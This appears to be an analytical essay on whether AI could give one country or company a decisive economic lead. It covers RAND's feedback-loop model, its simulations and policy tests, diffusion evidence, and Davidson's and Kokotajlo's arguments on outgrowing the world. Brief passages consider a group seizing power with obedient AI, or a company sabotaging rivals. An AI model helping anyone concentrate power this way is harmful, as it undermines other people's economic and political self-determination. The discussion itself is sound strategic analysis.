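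The revenue loop alone is strong enough to keep poorly funded labs away from the frontier, but it has not yet given any of the richest American companies a lasting advantage over the others. It is stronger than the data loop because followers can distill a model's answers more easily than they can find $50 billion a year for compute.

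## When do the loops together overpower diffusion?

Each loop may be too weak to secure a lead by itself, but the loops strengthen one another. Better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for chips, and more chips let the leader run more AI and learn from it. Tobias Sytsma of RAND built the model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to find out when the combined loops overpower diffusion. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can already do any work a person can do.

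Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that keeps widening and that the follower cannot erase in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. A first-mover advantage, by contrast, is only a temporary head start.

### The three gaps

The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology ($\Delta x$), in how widely it uses AI across its economy ($\Delta z$), and in hardware ($\Delta h$). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means 100 times. The gaps change as follows:

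$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
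| $\lambda_x$ | How the technology gap affects its own growth: diffusion if negative, self-reinforcement if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
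| $\mu$ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\Delta y$ | The gap in income per person | Follows from the other gaps |

A $\lambda_x$ of −0.14 means diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. The $\min$ term limits the leader's learning to AI it has the hardware to run. The $\tau$ term slows deployment whenever deployment gets ahead of hardware.

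Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Suppose hardware is ample. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is $\Delta x + \Delta z$. If investment responds slowly, the gap is only 70% of this at first and reaches the full amount as the leader's capital builds up. Slow investment therefore delays the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it.

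### Two thresholds

Once the head starts have faded, only the feedback matters. Suppose first that the leader has all the hardware it needs. Its deployment lead keeps improving its technology, while diffusion wears that improvement away. The two balance when

$$\Delta x = \frac{\beta}{|\lambda_x|}\,\Delta z$$

In the same way, a technology lead of $\Delta x$ supports a deployment lead of $\rho\,\Delta x/|\lambda_z|$. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies the deployment lead by $\beta\rho/(\lambda_x\lambda_z)$. If this is more than 1, each lead supports a larger one, so the gaps widen when

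$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

This applies even if $\lambda_x$ is negative, meaning that technology is spreading to the follower. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and it doesn't require self-improving AI.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI that its chips can run, so $\Delta h$ takes the place of $\Delta z$ in the technology equation. With fast investment, the income gap becomes $\Delta x + \Delta h$, and the hardware equation becomes

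$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \mu\,\Delta x + (\lambda_h + \mu)\,\Delta h$$

The loop now runs from hardware to technology to income and back to hardware. By the same reasoning, the gaps widen when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Through this loop, a chip shortage can benefit the leader, because the leader has more money than the follower to expand its supply. But buying hardware takes a lot of income, and $\mu$ is at most 0.1 in the simulations, while $\rho$ can be as high as 1. So the hardware loop is usually much weaker than the flywheel.

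### The "stable gap" case

Sytsma illustrates the model with several hypothetical cases. In the "stable gap" case, $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_z$ and $\lambda_h$ are all −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05.

With ample hardware, $\beta\rho$ (0.08) exceeds $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ (0.0225), so the gaps would double about every five years. (Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that had been twice as advanced would become four times as advanced.) But the leader would soon run short of chips, because on this path its hardware lead would be only about 30% as large as its deployment lead.

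With scarce hardware, $\beta\mu$ is 0.01, which is less than $\lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$ at 0.015, so the gaps close. But they would take more than 30 years to halve, so the case looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulated.

Scarce hardware is therefore all that keeps this leader from pulling away, and higher spending could remove that constraint. The case diverges once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.064, which by RAND's conversion means spending about 6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world GDP. Spending 10%, Sytsma's upper limit, would be a mobilisation on a wartime scale.

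The same two tests explain the other cases.

| Case | Ample hardware: $\beta\rho$ against $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | Scarce hardware: $\beta\mu$ against $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Gaps close very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Gaps widen |
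| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Gaps widen |

In the development flywheel case, diffusion is faster than in the stable gap case, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, so the leader learns a great deal from using its AI. In the intelligence explosion case, $\lambda_x$ is 0.1, and the technology gap would widen even without gains from deployment or hardware.

### The simulations

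Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Half of the runs use fast investment and half use slow investment, and the leader's head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it fades.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
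|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The leader's income must grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years. The choice of 100 hardly matters, because a 50-fold threshold would raise the share by only about one percentage point.

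A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely, but it barely changes how often gaps close. Whether a lead grows depends only on how strong the feedback is, so in an unstable run even a tiny lead keeps growing. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, by contrast, a small lead can disappear by chance before lock-in.

The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, meet the mathematical definition of a decisive economic advantage because their gaps are widening, but they do not yet fit the verbal definition. After 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's, so the follower could still do a great deal.

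Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive $\lambda_x$. Another 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely gets that far because the leader's hardware soon limits it, as in the stable gap case. According to Sytsma's essay on the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

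### What happens if the follower intervenes?

Sytsma then reran the 100-fold cases from the moment the leader's income reached five times the follower's, and tested two kinds of policy. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example by limiting its access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules.

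| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap prevented, with self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

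When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

The development flywheel case shows why denial works so well against the slower loops. Strong denial reduces both $\beta$ and $\mu$ by 30%, which roughly halves their product, and makes the technology and hardware gaps close faster. In the scarce-hardware test, the product falls from 0.09 to 0.044, while the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.042. The leader is still just above the threshold, but its lead grows by less than 1% a year instead of about 15%.

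Denial does much less against self-reinforcing technology, partly because Sytsma assumed a mild policy. Even the strong version lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06. Since the positive values of $\lambda_x$ are spread evenly up to 0.5, this turns only about 12% of them negative, close to the 11.5% of gaps that it prevents. The two figures differ slightly because denial also weakens the other loops and the runs that reach 100-fold tend to have a higher $\lambda_x$. A policy that lowered $\lambda_x$ by 0.25 would turn half of the positive values negative. So the simulations show that mild interference with research is not enough to stop a strong intelligence explosion, but they do not rule out that stronger interference could.

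Acting earlier helps in either case. If strong denial begins while the income gap is still small, it prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps that involve self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma concludes that a weak policy applied early can do more than a strong one applied late. But early on, coalitions have less evidence that they need to act.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The table's shares, which run from 39% to 62%, depend on how often the random draws include strong feedback. Sytsma chose the ranges to cover many possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is, so the shares are not estimates of the chance that a leader in AI becomes 100 times as rich as its follower.

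The range for $\lambda_x$ matters most. It runs evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3} = 62.5\%$$

of the draws are positive. A positive $\lambda_x$ always makes the gaps widen in this model, so well over half of the runs diverge before any other loop plays a part.

Splitting the runs by the sign of $\lambda_x$ shows the effect of this choice. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 20% chance but accepts the rest of the model would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

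The ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$ are also generous. If all the runs without self-reinforcement had ample hardware, about 86% of them would diverge. A $\beta$ of 0.5, the middle of its range, means a leader using AI 2.7 times as widely as its follower would improve its technology about 65% a year faster. The evidence on user data suggests a much smaller effect for general-purpose models. In the stable gap case, a $\beta$ below 0.056 would let the gaps close even with ample hardware.

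### How much of a research speed-up stays private?

The upper limit of 0.5 for $\lambda_x$ comes from a short calculation:

$$\lambda_x \approx \theta \times s \times (m - 1) \times 1.4$$

AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast ($m = 4$), that half of software progress counts as better technology in the model ($s = 1/2$), and that the follower misses a quarter of the extra progress ($\theta = 1/4$). These values give $1.4(m - 1)s\theta \approx 0.53$, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

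The value of $m$ comes from Eth and Davidson's guess about full automation, which they prefaced with "We can only speculate". RAND gives no measurement to support the value of $\theta$, and the result is very sensitive to $\theta$. The table assumes that everything else stays the same, including how likely a given kind of run is to reach a 100-fold gap.

| Share of the speed-up that stays private ($\theta$) | Upper limit of $\lambda_x$ | Runs with self-reinforcement | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
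|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (RAND) | 0.50 | 62.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 41% | At most 35% |
| 5% | 0.11 | 26% | At most 24% |
| 2% | 0.04 | 12% | At most 14% |

The lower shares are ceilings because weaker self-reinforcement takes longer to build a 100-fold gap, so fewer of those runs would reach one within 20 years. A smaller speed-up also lowers the limit. If AI made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which is the middle of Cotra's range for Anthropic in October 2026, the limit would be 0.26 even if a quarter of the gain stayed private.

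The right value of $\theta$ also depends on who the leader is. Among the top American companies it is probably small, because OpenAI seems to have sped up as well and companies sell one another access to their models. It could be larger between the United States and China, especially if American companies kept their best models to themselves. Even then, RAND's calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. It would be very hard for the leader to remain the only one for 20 years when followers are about half a year behind.

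### A faster pace is not a self-widening gap

A deeper problem with the calculation is that Sytsma takes Eth and Davidson's figure for how fast software might improve and uses it as the rate at which a gap compounds. If the leader improves faster than the follower by a fixed amount each year, the technology gap grows by that amount each year. Using the same number as $\lambda_x$ instead makes the gap grow in proportion to its own size, so its growth keeps accelerating.

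The two start out almost the same and then diverge greatly. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, the number is 0.5 a year in both cases, and there are no other loops.

| Years | Advantage if 0.5 is a fixed extra pace | Advantage if 0.5 is $\lambda_x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 5 | 24 times | About 4,600 times |
| 10 | About 300 times | About $5 \times 10^{44}$ times |

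No technology could improve by the last of these amounts, so the equations must stop holding well before then. Sytsma acknowledges that they are only a first approximation. Technology could still reinforce itself in this way for a time, if better AI sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But a fourfold increase in the pace of research does not show how strong that effect would be.

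The economist Li Gan treats the leader's extra speed as a fixed amount in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long rivals could sustain an agreement to pause AI. The gap $G$ between leader and follower changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta G$$

where $\nu$ is the leader's speed, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in each period. As the gap grows, diffusion removes more of it, until the gap settles at

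$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

A leader in this model can get far ahead, but its advantage eventually levels off at a size that depends on how fast its technology diffuses. RAND's inputs imply that automated research would add about 2.1 a year to the leader's pace before diffusion. At the fastest diffusion in RAND's range, 0.3 a year, the leader's technology would still end up about 1,100 times as good as the follower's. In Gan's example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, or about 1.3 a year in the same units. At that rate, the leader's technology would end up about 5 times as good.

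Both figures assume that the follower never automates its own research. If it automated its research one year after the leader and then improved at the same pace, a leader that started level with it would be at most about 6 times ahead with RAND's fastest diffusion, or about 3 times with Gan's. After that, diffusion would start closing the gap.

### How fast is diffusion?

The difference between 0.3 and 1.3 a year is therefore enough to change the conclusion. Gan's figure is illustrative, because it comes from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. RAND's range comes mostly from studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, typically about 15% a year.

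The lags measured in 2026 offer a rough check. When a follower keeps pace with the leader, the share of its progress that comes from diffusion is about

$$\delta \times \text{time lag}$$

If the follower is half a year behind, diffusion supplies only 15% of its progress even at RAND's fastest rate, and its own research has to supply the other 85%. That seems too much for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute. In Greenblatt's simple model of software progress, such a lab could manage only about 35% of the leader's pace by itself. If diffusion supplies the other 65%, $\delta$ is about 1.3 a year, almost the same as Gan's figure.

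This estimate relies on Greenblatt's assumed exponents, so the close match is partly luck. It also concerns AI models, while technology in RAND's model includes how well a whole economy works, which probably spreads more slowly. But for AI software, RAND's range of diffusion rates looks too low. With $\beta$, $\rho$ and $\lambda_z$ at the middle of their ranges and ample hardware, the gaps widen unless the diffusion rate is above about 1.1 a year. RAND's fastest rate is far below that, while a rate of 1.3 would be just enough to close the gaps.

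Leaderboards provide some direct evidence that followers improve faster when they are further behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured how much 12 developers improved when they released new models, in eight categories such as coding and creative writing. It used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A developer that was 10 points further behind its best rival in a category improved by 4.8 points more. From July 2024 to September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model also fell by 53%, and its lead over the 50th fell by 66%.

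This fits a catch-up force that grows in proportion to the gap, which is what a negative $\lambda_x$ means in RAND's model. But it doesn't show that copying caused the catch-up, since developers may have spent more on fixing their weaknesses. Visitors to a website may also fail to notice differences that matter in research or cyberattacks. Most of the data come from before AI was doing much of the research, so they cannot show whether catch-up would continue once research is automated.

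### Catch-up that gets stronger with the gap

Catch-up might also grow more than proportionally with the gap. A follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to try, whereas one close behind has already used the easy ideas. Raman and colleagues found the strongest catch-up among the weakest models, which is weak evidence for this. Sytsma suggests adding such a force to the RAND model, and notes that the gap would then become very large but finite, instead of growing forever.

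A simple version adds a term with the square of the gap:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x - c\,(\Delta x)^2$$

Here $c$ is how quickly catch-up strengthens, and the gap stops growing at $\lambda_x/c$. If $\lambda_x$ is 0.2, the leader's technology ends up about 55 times as good as the follower's when $c$ is 0.05, but only 2.7 times as good when $c$ is 0.2. Nobody has measured $c$ for AI, so a limit on the gap is not necessarily reassuring. A leader 55 times ahead might be able to prevent any further catching up, for example by cutting off the follower's chip supply.

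### What the equations leave out

Some of the RAND model's omissions make the leader's position look weaker than it might be. In the model, more hardware improves the leader's technology only by letting it deploy more AI and learn from its use. The model leaves out the extra experiments that a lab could run with more chips, although labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Investors can also pay for hardware before the income arrives, as Anthropic's lenders did, so a leader could build faster than its current income would allow. The model also holds $\beta$ constant in each run, but it might rise as AI takes on harder work and produces more useful data. Gaps that are closing today could then widen later.

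Sytsma also leaves out factors that would help the follower. In the model, the two blocs do not trade, although the follower could get richer by buying the leader's AI services. The leader has no trouble controlling its AI, and its government and voters do not slow deployment. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in any job. If some work still needs people, a deployment lead adds less to income, though the gaps can still widen.

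The model also leaves out alliances, and it could not show their benefits without major changes. Sytsma measures deployment and income per person, so two identical followers that merged would look no stronger than one of them alone. In reality, they would have twice as many chips and researchers, and each would gain some ideas it had lacked. They might overtake the leader in hardware, and the same loops would then start to benefit them.

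Because the gap is measured per person, a country's economic weight against the rest of the world also depends on its population. A country with 4% of the world's people would need an income per person 24 times everyone else's to match their total income. With a 100-fold gap, it would have about four times their total. But with the 5-fold gap where the simulated policies begin, it would have only about a fifth of their total, so the others would still be far stronger if they could combine.

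## Could one country outgrow all the others combined?

RAND's model has a leader and only one follower. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leader could produce more than all other countries combined. He considers only economics, not war. A country that outgrew the rest of the world could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, so its rivals might never have an obvious reason to unite against it.

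### Growth that speeds up with size

Big economies do not currently grow faster just because they are big. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both intellectual and physical work.

Today, a country can use its output to build more machines but not to make more workers, and extra machines are little use without people to run them. If AI and robots supply the labour, output can buy both. Doubling output then doubles machines and labour, which doubles output again, so the economy can keep growing at a steady rate even without new ideas. A larger economy also funds more research, which makes every machine and robot more productive. This raises the growth rate, so growth becomes superexponential.

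Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds a similar loop in most of human history. More ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. The loop ended around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year.

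Most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. Growth might be limited by a few jobs that AI cannot do, or new ideas might get harder to find too quickly for growth to speed up. Davidson calls growth of over 30% a year plausible but far from certain.

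His illustration of how a lead would then grow uses the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year at the start, and another produces 50.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
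|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so it must stop being valid before then. The smaller economy stays about 33 years behind the larger one. As with AI capabilities, a constant time lag can hide a gap that is getting much bigger.

The formula also assumes that size has a very strong effect on growth. A more general version makes the growth rate proportional to $Y^{\varepsilon}$, with Davidson's formula as the case $\varepsilon = 1$. The table shows how much the larger economy must grow before its share rises from two thirds to 99%.

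| $\varepsilon$ | Effect of doubling an economy on its growth rate | Growth needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles it | About 100-fold |
| 0.5 | Raises it by 41% | About 470-fold |
| 0.2 | Raises it by 15% | About 107,000-fold |
| 0 | None | No amount is enough |

With weak increasing returns, the leader would probably run short of energy or raw materials long before it outgrew everyone else. Nobody knows what $\varepsilon$ would be in an automated economy.

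### A leader needs more than half

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the larger trading bloc would grow faster, not the larger country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone got AGI at the same time and the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would be three times as large as America's and, by the formula, would grow three times as fast. A leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

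Davidson doubts that the United States could get past half of world output by bargaining with one country at a time. While it is below half, its share would shrink towards zero without trade, so it has little power to demand terms that raise its share. Above half, it would have the stronger bargaining position.

A country that gets AGI first might come to produce more than half of world output before the others have it. Davidson thinks this quite plausible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, during what he describes as the industrial revolution. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's combined. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the American share of world output would be about 72%. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20% to two thirds.

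However, the eightfold rise covers 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before the industrial revolution. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, puts Britain's share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen.

| Period | Rise in British output relative to everyone else's | American share after the same rise | Chinese share after the same rise |
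|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1913 | 7.8-fold | 72% | 66% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3-fold | 53% | 45% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8-fold | 37% | 31% |

With the dates that best fit the industrial revolution, the United States barely gets past half of world output and China does not. About half of Britain's rise in share between 1700 and 1870 also came from its population growing faster than the world's, although an AI leader could get a similar boost by building more AI workers. In Maddison's tables, which start in the year 1, no country produces more than about a third of world output. Britain also lost its lead, and by 1913 its share had fallen to 8.2%, while America's had more than doubled since 1870 to 18.9%.

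Britain's experience does not set an upper limit for AI. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will raise GDP by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even if America got the full 45% and nobody else gained anything, its share would rise only from 25% to 33%. But those forecasts assume that AI replaces only some human labour. For AI that can do all human work, the report cites a model by Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% every year. If America grew at that rate and everyone else at 3%, its economy would overtake all the others combined in a little over three years.

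The United States could plausibly pass half of world output, but it would need almost complete automation and several years in which the rest of the world had nothing comparable. Followers are about half a year behind in AI models, so a lead of several years looks hard to achieve.

A bloc would need less growth than a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%, and South Korea and Taiwan would add a little more. Without the European Union, the total falls to about 35%. Both a leader trying to outgrow its rivals this way and the rivals trying to stop it therefore need the European Union on their side.

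### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips are the clearest example. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A leader that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these companies know before it could make such chips itself.

Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but thinks a determined leader might do it anyway. In his example, a sudden split cuts everyone's output to a third, which leaves the leader with the same share as before. Recovering from such a loss would take about 37 years at today's growth rates, but 19 months if output doubled every year. The leader could also decouple gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Or it could use the threat of a split to negotiate a trade deal that let it keep pulling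 ahead.

The example assumes that a split hurts both sides equally. A split would be a big risk for a leader with just over half of world output, because the leader might lose more than the others. Suppose it starts with 55% and loses two thirds of its output, while the others lose half of theirs. The leader's share drops to 45%, and the others can now outgrow it. Growing fast enough to make up the losses would also depend on chips and robots, which a split would make scarce.

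### Factories abroad

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that others had invented. Despite the difficulties already described, a leader can guard its AI methods, but physical products are harder to protect because a rival can buy one and take it apart.

Davidson also has an economic reason to expect a lot of diffusion after AGI. The leader would have plenty of AI that can think, but thinking is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore make a lot of money by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots can then build the next generation in Germany,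 and the German government can tax what they produce.

The early stages of automation would probably strengthen this effect. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the first big gains to come from AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They expect robot factories that run without people to come later. A country with 4% of the world's people would have few workers of its own to direct, so it would have to share the first stage with other countries or do without most of the gains.

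Who keeps the profits depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single American seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several compete, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. American companies could also use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy American products.

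To outgrow the world, the leader's government would have to block many sales that make both buyer and seller richer. The rest of the world also learns something about the technology from each sale, which reduces the leader's future share, but the seller has no reason to consider that. A ban would cost AI companies much of their income and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to making themselves and friendly democracies poorer to dominate those democracies.

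Davidson sees two ways a government might restrict trade anyway. A small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and then ban whatever trade it liked. Or the United States and its allies could keep AGI from authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. He considers the second more likely. In that case, the allies would share the technology and outgrow the rest of the world as a bloc.

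### Would the winners split again?

Davidson's last objection is that the winners would have reason to fear one another. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49, a group of 26 within the bloc could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who thinks ahead might refuse to join the first bloc, because they could lose in a later round.

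He gives several reasons why this might not stop them. People who stage coups take similar risks. Members of a bloc might share an ideology that no smaller group could use to exclude the rest, or use AI to make promises they cannot later break. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. The last reason seems the strongest, but it does not apply to an alliance. In an American-led bloc, the United States would produce about half of the output from the start, and its smaller allies would have to trust it never to go on without them.

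Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He says he holds his conclusions lightly and is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

### Resources in space

A leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could dwarf every economy on the planet.

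Claiming resources in space would help a country that is already far ahead more than one that is trying to get there. If a country with 60% of world output can claim only 60% of the solar system, its share stays the same. Rivals who understood the stakes would also try hard to stop it from claiming more. Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. Its share would normally fall as it approached the limits of what technology can do and others caught up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, equally good technology would not help the others much. It is unclear whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson does not try to settle the question.

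### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow everyone else, but he finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get a temporary lead by automating its research, then protect that lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Once AI did far more intellectual work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour.

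It would still need factories, machines and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, and Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

and would own more than everyone else combined.

Monthly doubling is far faster than most estimates. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots and their factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry and also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year for a fully automated economy. With yearly doubling, the company would have only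 $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years.

Robot production is also starting from a low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Even at that pace, it would take more than six years to reach 100 million a year. Production of robotic arms, which is much more established, was doubling only every eight years. These figures come from an industry run by people, so they are weak evidence of how fast superintelligent AI could expand it.

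The company would also need help from other firms, which have no reason to provide it for free. Davidson points out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the next company to develop equally good AI. Governments could tax the company's factories or, as Christiano expected, seize them.

### Kokotajlo's small country

Daniel Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious. In an online discussion of the essay, he argued that China, or maybe even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, provided that other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo. He thought even an embargo might fail. The condition is still a big one, because force and embargoes are the main things a coalition could use.

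In his scenario, Israel has superintelligent AI and the United States needs another six months to develop it. He conceded that this was unlikely, because a country with ten times Israel's computing power would catch up quickly. Israel sells new drugs, films, games and software to the whole world and spends the money on minerals, other materials and labour. It uses these to build robot factories, which build better ones. By the time the Americans are converting their first factories, Israel is mass-producing advanced robots and weapons.

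Davidson agreed that six months could be an enormous lead during such a takeoff. He guessed it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But the software feedback loop must eventually stop producing gains, and then a follower like Germany would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of fast growth ahead, Germany would have time to catch up.

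Kokotajlo accepted the logic but not the timing. He expected AI and industry to take off together, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy when its rivals' AI caught up. The leader could then stop trading with them and keep growing. He also expected a leader that saw rivals six months behind to find a way to slow them down, using weapons or political manoeuvres its AI had devised.

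Both agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it got more than half of all useful physical capital before its software advantage disappeared. The table shows how fast its capital would have to grow. It assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same and that each country's share of capital equals its share of output.

| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed | Time per doubling, if it has six months | Time needed if capital doubles yearly |
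|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 1.6 years |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months | 2 years |
| Israel | About 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days | 7.6 years |
| Company with $250 billion | 0.06% | 10.6 | 17 days | 10.6 years |

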